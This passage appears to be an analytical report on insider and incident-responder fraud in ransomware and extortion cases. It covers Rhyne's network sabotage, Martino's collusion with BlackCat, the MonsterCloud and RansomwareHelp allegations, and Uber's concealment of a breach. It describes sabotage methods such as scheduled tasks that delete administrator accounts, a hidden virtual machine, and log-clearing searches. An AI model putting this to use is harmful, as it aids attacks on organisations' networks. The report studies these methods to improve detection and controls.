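Ordinary financial controls might well have missed the change. Oxford Biomedica's annual report for 2018 describes "clear separation of duties" in its finance processes, including the approval of disbursements. But two honest people who rely on the same altered email will both approve payment to the wrong address. A second approver helps prevent this kind of fraud only if they check the payment details against a source the first did not use.

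The company may already have had such a source without planning for it. The attacker had written to several senior people, so there were probably several copies of the demand, and Liles may have altered only one. The police were also working on the case and could have held a copy as evidence. But a copy helps only if someone compares it with the current payment instructions, and people under pressure from an extortionist may not think to do so.

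The check depends on when the company makes the copy. If prosecutors' dates are right, Liles first opened Nolan's mailbox on 2 March, which left about three days to preserve an unaltered original. A copy taken from that mailbox a week later might have contained Liles's payment address, and the company would then have wrongly trusted that address.

It also depends on who keeps the copy. Preserving a ransom email is the sort of job a company would give its IT security analyst, and Oxford Biomedica, with 321 staff in 2017, may not have had many other people with the right skills. If Liles had kept that copy, or administered the system that stored it, he could have altered it too.

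Even a genuine copy might not have settled the matter, because extortionists can change their payment address. Liles could have written from the near-identical email address to say that the old bitcoin address was no longer in use. That would have explained the mismatch, and the company would have had to decide whether the new message was genuine.

To check whether the demand came from the original attacker, the company could have compared the sender's address with the preserved copy, character by character, and then written to the original address to ask whether the payment details had changed. If the attacker had encrypted files, the company could also have asked for one to be unlocked, which Liles could not have done without the key. A sample of stolen data would have been weaker proof, because an employee might have access to the same files.

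Some demands contain only a link to the attackers' negotiation site, so the first message has no payment address to compare. The company then has to preserve the link and each message exchanged on the site. Even a correct address would not protect a victim from a hired negotiator who secretly tells the attackers how much the victim will pay.

Oxford Biomedica never agreed to pay, so a check made only before payment would never have happened, and Liles could have gone on reading the directors' email. Malwarebytes recommends keeping access rules in force during an emergency and withdrawing extra access once nobody needs it. Those measures might have kept him out of the mailbox, but only if he got in through rights the company had granted him. The police did not say whether he did.

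The company would have benefited more from comparing every new message with the preserved original as it arrived. It could have spotted the near-identical sender address in the first days of March, while Liles was still at work. This would have shown that a second person was writing to the company, but not who. Announcing the discovery to the whole response team would have warned Liles, who could have wiped his devices sooner and more thoroughly.

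## A New Jersey industrial company, 2023: an engineer posed as an intruder

On 25 November 2023 Daniel Rhyne, an engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, locked its administrators out of the network. He then posed as an outside intruder and emailed staff, threatening to shut down the company's servers unless it paid 20 bitcoin, worth about $750,000. Sharp had also posed as an outside attacker at Ubiquiti, but he had threatened to publish stolen code.

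Most of the public detail comes from *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (2024), the criminal complaint by FBI agent Timothy Lee. Lee had to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for the charges, and wrote that he had left out some of what he knew. Rhyne pleaded guilty on 1 April 2026 to extortion and to intentionally damaging a computer. His plea did not cover the complaint's third charge, wire fraud, which carried the longest maximum sentence. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes* (2026), summarised the sabotage and the ransom email but not the evidence that identified him, which no jury weighed because he pleaded guilty.

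Judge Michael Shipp sentenced Rhyne to 32 months in prison on 28 September 2026. Prosecutors have never named the company. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) reported that the news site NJ.com had identified it as Messer, a supplier of industrial and medical gases.

### Locking out every administrator at once

Rhyne was a core infrastructure engineer and the company's expert on hosting virtual machines. He attacked through the domain controller, the server that checks who may log in to a Windows network. A domain administrator can change settings for every computer and user on the network and delete other domain administrators' accounts.

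The attack took place on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, when few staff were likely to be at work. From about 8:12 that morning, Lee wrote, someone using a legitimate domain administrator account created about 16 scheduled tasks on the domain controller. A scheduled task tells Windows to run a program at a set time. Six of the tasks were due to run that day, starting at 4 p.m. They would delete 13 domain administrator accounts and change the passwords of 301 ordinary users and of the administrator account that had created the tasks.

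The same six tasks would also change the passwords of local administrator accounts, which control individual machines. Two of these accounts gave access to 254 servers, and two gave access to 3,284 workstations.

At about four o'clock, the company's network administrators began to receive password reset notices. They soon found that every domain administrator account was gone except one, whose new password Rhyne had chosen.

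Rhyne needed to delete all the domain administrator accounts together, because a single remaining administrator could have recreated the deleted accounts, reset the passwords and cancelled the other tasks. If he had deleted the accounts by hand, a colleague who noticed the first few deletions might have locked him out before he finished. Scheduling the deletions also meant he did not have to be at a keyboard when they happened.

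Staff who have lost their domain administrator accounts can often still log in to a machine through its local administrator account and repair it. Changing the local passwords blocked this. As Topping points out, the figure of more than 3,500 computers describes what Rhyne planned, and the complaint does not establish that the change worked on every machine. Where it did work, employees whose own passwords had not changed could presumably still log in. The company would have lost a means of repairing those machines, which mattered mainly because it had also lost the other means.

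The ransom email arrived at 4:44 p.m. from an outside address, with the subject line "Your Network Has Been Penetrated". The sender wrote that all the IT administrators had been locked out or deleted and all the backups deleted. He threatened to shut down another 40 random servers each day for ten days unless the company paid €700,000 in bitcoin by 2 December. He may have quoted the sum in euros to sound like a foreign gang, although Lee did not say so.

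The recipients could see that the administrators had lost their access, which must have made the claim about backups easier to believe. The claim mattered because restoring a backup of the domain controller was an obvious way to recover the deleted accounts. Lee did not confirm that Rhyne had deleted any backups.

Rhyne had prepared fewer shutdowns than he threatened. The email implied up to 400, while the remaining tasks would have shut down "dozens" of servers from 3 December. It is unclear whether any of those tasks ran. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that Rhyne carried out the threat in the following days, but Lee described only what would happen "if executed". Prosecutors later wrote that Rhyne threatened to "continue" shutting down servers, which suggests that some had already been shut down.

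According to Topping, public records do not show how long the lockout lasted or whether it interrupted gas production or deliveries. Still, deleting accounts can stop an organisation from working. Topping compares the case to that of a former IT employee who attacked an Iowa school district by deleting accounts and revoking staff access. Prosecutors said those attacks suspended classes for several hours in January 2025.

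The company does not seem to have paid. *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Arrested for Attempted Data Extortion* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2024) calls the scheme an attempt and mentions no payment.

### The hidden virtual machine

Rhyne had spent more than two weeks preparing. On the morning of 9 November, according to Lee, the user of Rhyne's work laptop opened a company spreadsheet of passwords, including the one for the domain administrator account later used to create the tasks. The same day, someone set up an unauthorised virtual machine on the company's network.

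Over the next two weeks, the user of this hidden machine repeatedly connected to the administrator account by remote desktop, a program for viewing and controlling a computer from elsewhere. On 15 November the user copied a set of Windows administration tools to the domain controller, including the one that would change the local passwords. A week later the user searched the web for how to delete an account, shut down a computer remotely and "clear all windows logs" from the command line.

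The hidden machine was a reasonable disguise because anyone who checked the domain controller would have found a legitimate account in use from an unfamiliar computer, much as if an outsider had stolen a password and got into the network. Rhyne's job also gave him the skills to build the machine without help.

But Rhyne connected to the hidden machine from his work laptop, using his own account, and company employees discovered those connections during an internal investigation. Sharp had put a commercial VPN between himself and his employer, while Rhyne relied on a machine inside his employer's network, where the company could examine it. Lee did not allege that Rhyne cleared the logs, or shortened how long the company kept them, as Sharp had.

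He also used the same password, "TheFr0zenCrew!", for the hidden machine, the 301 user accounts and the email account that sent the demand. Lee did not explain how investigators learned the email account's password. The match linked the sabotage to the email, which had come from outside the company and might otherwise have had no technical connection to it. It also made it very unlikely that the sender was a second person exploiting somebody else's attack, as Liles had done at Oxford Biomedica. It did not show who the attacker was, since an outsider could have used the same password everywhere.

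### Why the records were stronger together

Rhyne could have disputed the account logs by claiming that someone had stolen his password, which does happen. Maxwell Schultz, a contractor who attacked the network of a company that had dismissed him, hid his identity by using another employee's account and so led investigators to that account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer’s network in retaliation*.

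A stolen password would not explain why the connections to the hidden machine also came from Rhyne's laptop. An outsider would have needed to control the laptop as well, perhaps through malware.

Building records placed Rhyne at the company's headquarters when someone used the laptop. On 14 November he entered at about 7:05 a.m., and his account logged in to the laptop two minutes later and reached the hidden machine at about 7:55. Lee described similar sequences on 9 and 21 November. Security cameras had also recorded Rhyne coming in, which matters because an entry log records only whose badge opened the door, and people can lend or lose badges.

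When Rhyne was not at headquarters, the laptop connected from his home IP address. It did so at 7:06 on the morning of the attack, 42 minutes before someone started the remote session used to create the tasks.

The records showed that Rhyne was with his laptop, but they did not prove that he was the person using the hidden machine. Many employees log in a few minutes after they arrive, and malware on the laptop would also have moved with him between home and office.

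The web browsing is much harder to explain away. Lee wrote that from 9 to 25 November, browsing on the laptop stopped whenever there was browsing on the hidden machine. One person switching between the two would produce this pattern. An outsider using the hidden machine while Rhyne did his ordinary work would probably have browsed at the same time as him at least once.

The searches also pointed to Rhyne. On 15 November, a week before the searches on the hidden machine, someone using Rhyne's account on the laptop had looked up how to change a local administrator's password remotely. An infrastructure engineer might well look up such a command for his job, but an outsider would then have had to choose the same method by coincidence.

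Rhyne would therefore have needed a different excuse for almost every record, and the excuses would have had to be consistent. Malware could explain the use of his laptop, for instance, but not the pauses in his browsing. If investigators had relied on the account logs alone, he could have explained them all by claiming that someone had stolen his password.

He would also have struggled to falsify all the records. Building managers often keep the door logs and camera footage, while IT staff keep the login records and an internet provider knows which customer had a particular IP address. An engineer who deleted his own logins would still have appeared in the footage, and a morning when he came to work but apparently never used his computer might have looked odd.

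That protection can be weaker than it appears, because door and camera systems often run on servers that the IT department administers, sometimes as virtual machines. Lee did not say where the company stored its building records, but if they were on such servers, its expert on virtual machines may have been able to reach them too. The building records are independent only if nobody who can alter the login records can also alter the building records, whichever department owns them.

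The clocks also have to agree. Lee's timings depend on gaps as short as two minutes. If the door system had been ten minutes fast, Rhyne could have seemed to arrive after someone had already logged in to his laptop, which would have supported the theory that an outsider did it. Investigators can correct for a clock that runs fast or slow if they check it before somebody resets it.

Neither Lee nor the prosecutors described Rhyne as taking part in the response, though Lee did not name the employees who carried out the internal investigation. The case is therefore evidence of how an insider can stage an attack and how colleagues can trace it, but not of how a dishonest responder behaves.

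### How much power one account held

The company seems to have had 14 domain administrator accounts, counting the 13 that Rhyne set out to delete and the one he used. Any one of them could remove all the others, so the extra accounts gave no protection against an administrator who meant harm, and each one gave an attacker another password to steal. They were useful as spares if an administrator was ill or forgot a password.

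It is unclear how much of this power Rhyne's job gave him. Clubic reported that he had all the rights he needed to administer the network, but Lee did not say whether Rhyne had a domain administrator account of his own. He used a legitimate account whose password was in the spreadsheet, but he had no authority to use it as he did. If he also had his own administrator account, he presumably used the other one to keep his name out of the logs. If he did not, the spreadsheet gave him far more power than his employer had intended. Either way, anyone who could open the spreadsheet could take control of the network, and no review of job titles would have revealed this.

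Keeping that password out of a shared spreadsheet would have made the attack harder, though perhaps not impossible for an engineer with Rhyne's access. Requiring two people to authorise the deletion of administrator accounts would have obstructed him more directly. A spare administrator account for emergencies would not have helped if it belonged to the same domain, because Rhyne could have deleted it with the rest. The company needed a recovery method that no domain administrator could remove, such as an offline backup of the domain controller.

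The company also had chances to notice the preparations. The tasks sat on the domain controller for nearly eight hours before the first one ran. Between 10 and 25 November, according to Lee, the hidden machine was the only system that opened remote desktop sessions to the administrator account. An alert for any such session would have produced no false alarms in that period and would have first gone off about two weeks before the lockout. The company would have needed to send the alert to someone outside the infrastructure team, because Rhyne was the team's expert on virtual machines and his colleagues might well have asked him to explain the unfamiliar one.

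## DigitalMint and Sygnia, 2023: hired responders worked with the attackers

In 2023 five American organisations paid ransoms totalling about $75 million while their negotiator was secretly helping the attackers. They had hired DigitalMint, a firm that helps ransomware victims, and DigitalMint assigned the negotiations to its employee Angelo Martino. He told the attackers how much his clients could pay, and they gave him a share of the proceeds.

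Sharp, Liles and Rhyne each betrayed their own employer, while Martino betrayed his employer's clients. Real criminals had already broken into the clients' systems and demanded money, so he did not need to invent or impersonate an attacker.

Most of the detail comes from the *Factual Proffer* (2026), filed in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, in which Martino and the prosecutors agreed on what the government would prove at trial. It is stronger evidence than the indictment of Sharp or the complaint against Rhyne because Martino accepted it, but no jury tested it, and the two sides left out some of what they knew. The filing refers to "Company 1" and to numbered victims, but DigitalMint has confirmed that it employed Martino, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*.

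### How BlackCat shared its ransoms

The attackers used BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, a ransomware business that compromised more than 1,000 victims around the world. Affiliates broke into companies and managed their attacks through a website, the "panel", run by BlackCat's administrator. The administrator typically took 20 per cent of each ransom and the affiliate 80 per cent.

This split left the affiliate with plenty of money to pay an informant. Suppose a victim would normally pay $5 million, and inside information raises that to $8 million. The affiliate's share rises from $4 million to $6.4 million, so it could pay the informant $1 million and still be $1.4 million better off. These figures are illustrative, because the proffer does not give the percentage Martino received.

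The ransom note directed each victim to its own page on the panel. There, the victim could use a live chat to negotiate the price of a decryptor (the key that unlocks encrypted files) and a promise not to publish stolen data.

### Two conversations at once

Martino negotiated for his clients in this live chat, and DigitalMint and the client typically received saved copies. To do the job, he received details of the attack and, in most cases, of the client's insurance cover and negotiating strategy.

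From about April 2023 Martino also wrote to the attackers privately, through the messaging program Tox and a second tab on the panel, the "intermediary chat". Only he and the BlackCat side could open that tab. Its name suggests that BlackCat built it for people in his position. Magnus Jelen of Coveware, another ransomware response firm, told Lyngaas for *The ‘groundbreaking’ case of the cyber experts who allegedly broke bad* that some ransomware groups had developed ways for dishonest intermediaries to profit without the victim's full knowledge.

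Martino had no need to change anything in the official chat, so the saved copies were genuine and of little use for catching him. At Oxford Biomedica, a preserved original could have exposed Liles because he had changed the attacker's message.

The proffer's fullest quotations come from Martino's work for a hospitality company, which an affiliate attacked in about September 2023. In the private chat, Martino advised the attacker to search the company's stolen files for its insurance policy. He explained that the insurer was approving only small amounts, so the attacker should keep refusing the company's offers until Martino found out the most it would pay. He also suggested that the attacker answer the next message from Martino's own side by saying that the company had money and mentioning the insurer by name.

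Martino then wrote in the official chat, on the company's behalf, that it was losing money, that its loans would renew that year at double the interest, and that paying $17 million would put it out of business. He said it had been able to buy only a limited amount of bitcoin before the banks closed. He offered $1 million immediately and called this a very serious offer.

The attacker replied much as Martino had suggested, telling the company it could keep its million for the penalties and lawsuits that would follow if its data came out. The attacker said it knew about the company's insurance and how much the company could pay, so the company should contact the insurer and stop wasting time.

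In the private chat, Martino told the attacker that the client could not do without the decryptor and recommended threatening to delete it. He added that the client wanted to keep raising its offer and only the insurer was resisting. The client eventually paid about $16,484,000 in cryptocurrency.

Anyone who read only the official chat would have seen a negotiator claiming that the company had little money and an extortionist who did not believe him. The attacker's knowledge of the insurance might have looked odd, but there was an innocent explanation, which was that the attacker had read about it in the company's stolen files. That explanation would have been true if the attacker had followed Martino's advice to search them.

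If the attacker was demanding $17 million at the time of the $1 million offer, the company got a discount of about 3 per cent. That looks like a very poor result, but it is unclear what an honest negotiator would have achieved, because the proffer gives neither the company's insurance limit nor the lowest sum the attacker would have accepted.

Martino helped BlackCat against four other clients in the same way:

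| DigitalMint client | Approximate date of attack | Ransom paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | April 2023 | $26.793 million |
| Financial services company | October 2023 | $25.66 million |
| Hospitality company | September 2023 | $16.484 million |
| Retail company | October 2023 | $6.1 million |
| Medical company | October 2023 | $0.213 million |
| Total | | $75.25 million |

The total is what the clients paid, and some of them would probably have paid something without his interference. Nobody has published an estimate of how much he added. But in every case, he gave the attackers confidential information before they had agreed a price with the client, when it was most valuable to them.

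### What a second negotiator could and could not prevent

During the hospitality negotiation, Martino warned the attacker that he was working on the case with a "team member" and would sign in to the private chat when he could. This suggests that a second person made it harder for him to use the private chat. Martino worked remotely, so the two were probably not in the same room, but they may have been sharing a screen or taking turns in the official chat.

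The colleague evidently did not get in Martino's way for long. In the same message, Martino told the attacker how badly the client needed the decryptor, one of the most damaging things he could have revealed, and he needed only a few minutes alone to do it. He may also have mentioned the colleague as an excuse for slow replies, since he had no reason to be honest with the attackers either.

Martino did the damage by telling the attackers what he knew, and a colleague who read every word of the official chat would not have found out. A second negotiator can stop the first from making an offer the client has not approved or sending a message that plainly undermines the client, but Martino had no need to do either. DigitalMint could have limited the damage by telling him less.

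A rule requiring two negotiators might not protect a client, because the second could be corrupt too. The proffer does not identify the team member, and Martino's warning suggests that this person did not know about the private chat. But DigitalMint also employed Kevin Martin, a negotiator who was attacking companies with Martino that same year. Prosecutors have described only Martino as leaking clients' information. If DigitalMint had put both men on the same case, the rule would have given the client no protection.

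### The attacks on five other companies

Martino and Martin carried out these attacks with Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at another firm, Sygnia. In May 2023 Martino obtained a BlackCat affiliate login and shared it with the other two. American Banker reported that Goldberg broke into the victims' networks, Martin stole and encrypted the data, and Martino handled the negotiations and laundered the money.

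They first attacked a medical device company and a pharmaceutical company, both in about May. They then attacked a doctor's office in June, demanding $5 million; an engineering company in October, demanding $1 million; and a drone manufacturer in November, demanding $300,000. Only the medical device company paid, sending cryptocurrency worth about $1.274 million. The three men split what was left after BlackCat took its share.

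On an 80 per cent share, each man would have received about $340,000. Martino admitted receiving millions of dollars from his two schemes combined, so most of that money must have come from betraying DigitalMint's clients. He also took less risk in that scheme, because other criminals carried out the break-ins.

The victims who refused to pay were still harmed. The US Department of Justice noted in *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* that the conspirators had caused a leak of patient data from the doctor's office.

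The proffer does not describe any of these five companies as a client of DigitalMint or Sygnia. As far as the public record shows, the three men had skills from their jobs but no inside access to the companies. The proffer also does not describe Goldberg betraying any Sygnia client. This half of the case gives responders' employers reason to worry about whom they hire, but dividing duties during incident response would not have prevented these attacks.

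Published accounts disagree on some figures and dates. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Ransomware negotiator jailed for 70 months after he just helped infect victims*, put the initial demand on the medical device company at $10 million, while the proffer gives $1.38 million. Both could be right if the men lowered their demand, but the proffer does not mention a higher opening demand. Prosecutors dated the attacks from April to December 2023 in one announcement and from April to November in another. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* dates all five of the clients' payments between April and September, but the proffer dates three of the attacks on those clients to October. The proffer is the better guide because both sides agreed to it.

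### The sentences and DigitalMint's reply

All three men pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion, Martin and Goldberg in December 2025 and Martino in April 2026. American Banker dates Martino's plea to 20 April, but the Justice Department says 14 April, the day the court filed the proffer.

Judge K. Michael Moore sentenced Martin and Goldberg to 48 months each. The Justice Department announced on 30 April that they had been sentenced that day, so the 1 May date in its later *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* is probably a mistake. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries.

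Martino was sentenced to 70 months on 9 July. He had asked for 24 months (Holt, *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*, 2026) and cited his cooperation against the other two (TechSpot, *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers*, 2026). Prosecutors called him a "double agent" in their sentencing memo.

Authorities have seized about $10 million of his assets, including cryptocurrency, two houses, a food truck and a fishing boat. That is less than a seventh of what DigitalMint's five clients paid. Holt reported that Martino must also put 10 per cent of his earnings after prison towards his victims' losses. The court scheduled a hearing for 17 September 2026 to set the amount of restitution, but there seems to be no public report of the result.

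DigitalMint told CyberScoop that it had controls "consistent with industry standards", including background checks, and that Martino had hidden his conduct by using channels it could not see. The company fired him after learning of the investigation from the Justice Department in April 2025. Prosecutors have not alleged that DigitalMint knew about his conduct. Citing confidentiality, the company has not directly answered whether it refunded the clients.

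The evidence supports DigitalMint's claim that Martino deceived it. A background check is mostly useful for finding a bad record, and Martino's was respectable. He had worked for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and for TRM Labs, among others. Monitoring his internet traffic might not have helped much either, because his job required him to visit BlackCat's panel and the private chat was on the same site.

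But the standards DigitalMint says it met evidently allowed one employee to learn a client's limits and talk to its extortionists without anyone else knowing everything he told them. The company did not discover the betrayal itself, and it learned of the investigation about 18 months after the last of the five attacks on its clients. The public documents do not show how the government obtained the private messages, but it may have found them through the FBI's seizure of several BlackCat websites in December 2023.

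### MonsterCloud's alleged secret payments

In October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Zohar Pinhasi, owner of the Florida recovery firm MonsterCloud, who allegedly deceived many clients into paying ransoms without knowing it. Martino's clients, by contrast, knew they were paying a ransom but not that their negotiator was working for the attackers.

MonsterCloud advised victims not to pay and advertised its own decryption techniques. According to the US Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026), Pinhasi had no such technology, secretly bought decryption keys from the attackers and billed clients much more than he paid. He allegedly charged over $19 million in total and paid attackers over $8 million. In August 2023, prosecutors say, he paid about $8,200 for one client and charged about $150,000.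 The Hacker News' *MonsterCloud Owner Accused of Billing Over $19M While Secretly Paying Ransoms* (2026) describes a much smaller percentage markup on an alleged payment of about $236,000 in October 2021, for which the client paid about $380,000.

The difference between the two totals is not necessarily profit, since MonsterCloud had staff and other costs. Cybernews' *Cybersecurity CEO accused of pocketing millions by secretly paying hackers* dates the alleged scheme from June 2018 to June 2023, but the Justice Department's own example is from August, after that period ended.

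According to *אישום נגד "מומחה סייבר" ישראלי*, a report by the Israeli news site Ynet, prosecutors also allege that MonsterCloud charged between about $2,500 and $10,000 for a test phase in which it asked for two encrypted files and returned them unlocked. In many cases, prosecutors say, it had sent the files to the attackers, who unlocked them as part of the negotiation. A readable file showed the client that somebody had the key, but not that MonsterCloud had broken the encryption.

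A grand jury indicted Pinhasi on 23 September 2026, and he surrendered, pleaded not guilty and was released on bond, according to TecnoAndroid's *MonsterCloud, il titolare accusato*. He faces two counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. No court has ruled on the evidence.

He has not publicly answered the indictment beyond that plea. In 2019, he told reporters investigating the company that it never promised to recover data by any particular method and that its methods were a trade secret, according to ProPublica's *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims*. On its website, MonsterCloud says that it sometimes resorts to "other means" and that its service contract discloses all terms.

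The contracts may be Pinhasi's best defence, because some of them mentioned the possibility of contacting or paying the attackers. Prosecutors reply that those clauses presented contact as a last resort, but that Pinhasi usually contacted the attackers first. They also quote a May 2019 message in which he allegedly told a paid spokesperson that MonsterCloud had no proprietary technology for decrypting ransomware, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware recovery firm boss charged with secretly paying attackers and overcharging victims* (2026). If that message is genuine, it is hard to reconcile with the advertising, whatever the contracts allowed.

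A victim has good reason to care about a hidden ransom payment even if it gets its files back at a price it accepted. Several police agencies told ProPublica in 2019 that they had chosen MonsterCloud because they believed it would never pay a ransom. A client that doesn't know about a payment also can't check whether the recipient is under sanctions.

### How fees and secrecy create the opening

A negotiator who earns a percentage of the ransom earns more when the client pays more. A firm that charges for processing the payment loses that income if the client can restore its files from backups. Paying the negotiator a share of any reduction in the ransom rewards a high opening demand, which a negotiator in contact with the attackers could arrange. A fixed fee avoids these problems, though the negotiator earns nothing extra for bargaining hard.

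Lyngaas reported that Coveware no longer charges a processing fee to clients who pay ransoms, and Jelen said that advice on payment should be free from "incentive bias". Dropping the fee removes a reason for an honest firm to favour paying, but it would not have stopped Martino, whose reward came from BlackCat.

Martino gained from a high ransom. If the accusation against Pinhasi is true, he had an incentive to keep the ransom low, because a firm that quotes the client one price and secretly pays the attackers less keeps the difference. Such a firm may bargain very hard with the attackers and still overcharge its client.

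Secrecy makes both frauds harder to detect. Victims rarely want publicity, so two clients of the same negotiator are unlikely to compare results. The attackers know about the fraud but have little reason to reveal it, and a victim might not believe them, since extortionists would readily lie to turn a victim against its adviser. A senior Justice Department official told Lyngaas that people working on ransomware had heard rumours of misconduct for years before Martino's case. Another negotiator, a Canadian, now faces extortion charges, but his alleged conduct is unclear because the court has partly sealed the records, Satter and Vicens report in *Canadian ransomware negotiator arrested amid FBI hacker crackdown*.

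### What clients and insurers can check

A victim can begin by saving the ransom note and opening the attackers' chat itself. Krebs on Security's *CTO of ‘RansomwareHelp’ Indicted for Wire Fraud* (2026) describes a small accounting firm that did this in 2024, with help from Paul Ihme, co-founder of the security company Soteria. The accounting firm had paid a diagnostic fee to RansomwareHelp, another Florida firm that promised recovery without a ransom. Ihme found only one surviving copy of the note, in a backup. When he and the client used it to log in to the chat, they found that somebody had been negotiating there for several days.

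Ihme believes RansomwareHelp had used its remote access to delete the other copies so that the victim could not join the chat. Prosecutors have charged RansomwareHelp's co-founder only with wire fraud, and the charge is unproven. The check still helped the accounting firm, which moved to a more established negotiator and paid half of the $438,880 that RansomwareHelp had quoted. The same check would not have exposed Martino, because his clients already had the official chat.

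Clients should also ask in writing whether the responder will contact or pay the attackers, and whether it will do so first or only after other methods have failed. If the responder does pay, it should show the client the amount, the payment address and the transaction on the public ledger, and list its fee separately. If a firm refuses because its methods are a trade secret, the client has to trust it on what the client most needs to check.

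The best protection against a negotiator like Martino is to withhold the client's limit. The client and insurer can privately agree on the most they will pay and give the negotiator one approved offer at a time. He could still tell the attackers that the client was desperate, and he might guess the limit from how quickly approvals arrived, but he would not have the actual figure to sell. An honest negotiator would reasonably object that offers are harder to plan without knowing the limit. The attackers may also find the insurance policy among the stolen files, where Martino advised them to look.

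Dividing the work between firms gives only limited protection. If a separate company had sent the hospitality client's payment, it would have found a real attacker, a genuine payment address and a price the client had approved.

Insurers see more negotiations than individual victims do. For each negotiator, an insurer could record the opening demand, the final payment, the policy limit and how often the attackers seemed to know about the insurance. A single payment close to the limit means little, but a run of them under one negotiator would justify a closer look if colleagues facing the same ransomware group did better. However, Martino had only five such clients, and each may have had a different insurer, so DigitalMint was probably the only company that could have compared them all.

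Insurers can also test recovery firms before recommending them. According to Ynet, researchers tested MonsterCloud years before the indictment by posing as victims and supplying a ransom note with an email address they controlled. After MonsterCloud offered to help, an anonymous person wrote to that address asking to pay. Pinhasi said he did not remember the case and denied misleading clients.

The FBI later ran a similar test on RansomwareHelp, posing as both the victim and the attackers. According to the indictment, the co-founder agreed to buy the decryption key for about $6,000 in bitcoin and charged the supposed victim $16,010. An insurer could run such a test without paying anyone, because a firm that claims never to contact attackers would be exposed by contacting the invented one. The test would be less useful against a negotiator like Martino, who contacted attackers openly as part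 of his job, unless the tester posed as the attacker and offered him a bribe.

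## Uber, 2016: a security chief recorded a breach as a bug bounty

In late 2016 Uber paid $100,000 to hackers who had stolen data on tens of millions of people, and recorded the payment as a reward for security research. Its chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, helped draft an agreement in which the hackers promised that they had taken no data. Sullivan presented a real outside attack as authorised work, whereas Sharp had presented his own theft at Ubiquiti as an outside attack.

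Sullivan pleaded not guilty, so his case went to a jury, unlike those of Sharp, Liles, Rhyne and Martino. The jury convicted him in 2022, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025). The evidence is therefore better tested than in the earlier cases. But an appeals court asks only whether a rational jury could have convicted, and it reads the evidence in the prosecution's favour, so Sullivan's own account should also be considered.

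### The second breach

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's Amazon cloud storage in publicly visible code on GitHub and used it to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, then began investigating how Uber protected personal data and whether its statements on the subject were true.

Uber hired Sullivan in April 2015, a month after the inquiry opened. He had been a federal prosecutor and a founding member of a unit that handled computer hacking. He gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency. On 4 November 2016, FTC lawyers questioned him under oath about topics including encryption and the storage of access keys.

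By then hackers had already broken in again. In October they got into Uber's private GitHub account, found more Amazon keys in the code, and used them to download unencrypted data, including the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* gives the total as 57 million customers plus 600,000 drivers, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ* includes the drivers in the 57 million.

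The hackers emailed Sullivan ten days after his testimony. His response team checked that the email was not a hoax and began to work out what the hackers had. The team quickly saw the difficulty, and one comment in its shared log noted that "Joe was just deposed on this specific topic". Sullivan wrote that the breach might "play very badly based on previous assertions", which a witness at the trial took to mean what Uber had told the FTC.

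### Turning a ransom into a reward

A bug bounty programme, like the one Sharp had asked a colleague about at Ubiquiti, lets a company learn of flaws from outside researchers before criminals exploit them. Researchers who follow the programme's rules get paid without fear of prosecution. Sullivan had led the creation of Uber's programme. His lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that in the programme's first 100 days open to the public, Uber received more than 2,000 reports, fixed over 160 flaws and paid out more than $345,000.

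That is about $2,200 for each flaw fixed. Trial testimony put Uber's usual maximum at $10,000, so the hackers got ten times that. Sullivan's lawyers correctly point out that the programme's terms let Uber set rewards at its sole discretion, but this does not explain why Uber paid so much for this flaw. The hackers had found a key left in code, much as the 2014 hacker had. They had also kept a copy of the data, which a researcher does not need to prove that a key works. Uber was paying largely for their silence and for the deletion of that copy.

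Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who reported to Sullivan, described at the trial how the payment became a bounty. After the team learned that the hackers had driver's licence numbers, he said, Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark took this as an instruction. He came up with a theory that treated the hackers as Uber's own employees or agents, which would avoid triggering the company's duties to disclose the breach. Sullivan then told him that they would treat the incident as a bug bounty.

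In the non-disclosure agreement, the hackers declared that they had not taken or stored any data during their research, and that they had handed over or destroyed all information about the flaws. They also promised not to tell anyone about the flaws or their dealings with Uber without its written permission. In return, Uber agreed to pay them and not to seek "civil or criminal remedies" unless they broke a promise.

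According to Clark, the sentence about taking no data was Sullivan's idea. Clark told him that it was wrong, and Sullivan replied that it would stay. The sentence mattered because a company's duty to notify people usually depends on whether someone obtained their data. Anyone who later read the agreement without the response log would have seen a large payment for a bug report and no sign of a breach. The hackers also broke the literal terms of the agreement by signing it, so Uber's promise not to pursue them gave them less protection than it seemed to.

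Researchers often agree to keep a flaw quiet, so the confidentiality clause was not suspicious by itself. It bound the hackers but did not stop Uber from telling the FTC. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms, but Uber's staff tracked them down and had them sign again under their real names. This gave Uber a much better chance of enforcing their promise to delete the data. One of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty to computer hacking in 2019.

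### Who knew

Swaminathan and colleagues count 31 employees besides Sullivan who knew of the breach as it unfolded, though not all of these employees knew the same things.

| Person or body | What they knew |
|---|---|
| Response team | That hackers had taken driver's licence numbers, and that this might contradict what Uber had told the FTC |
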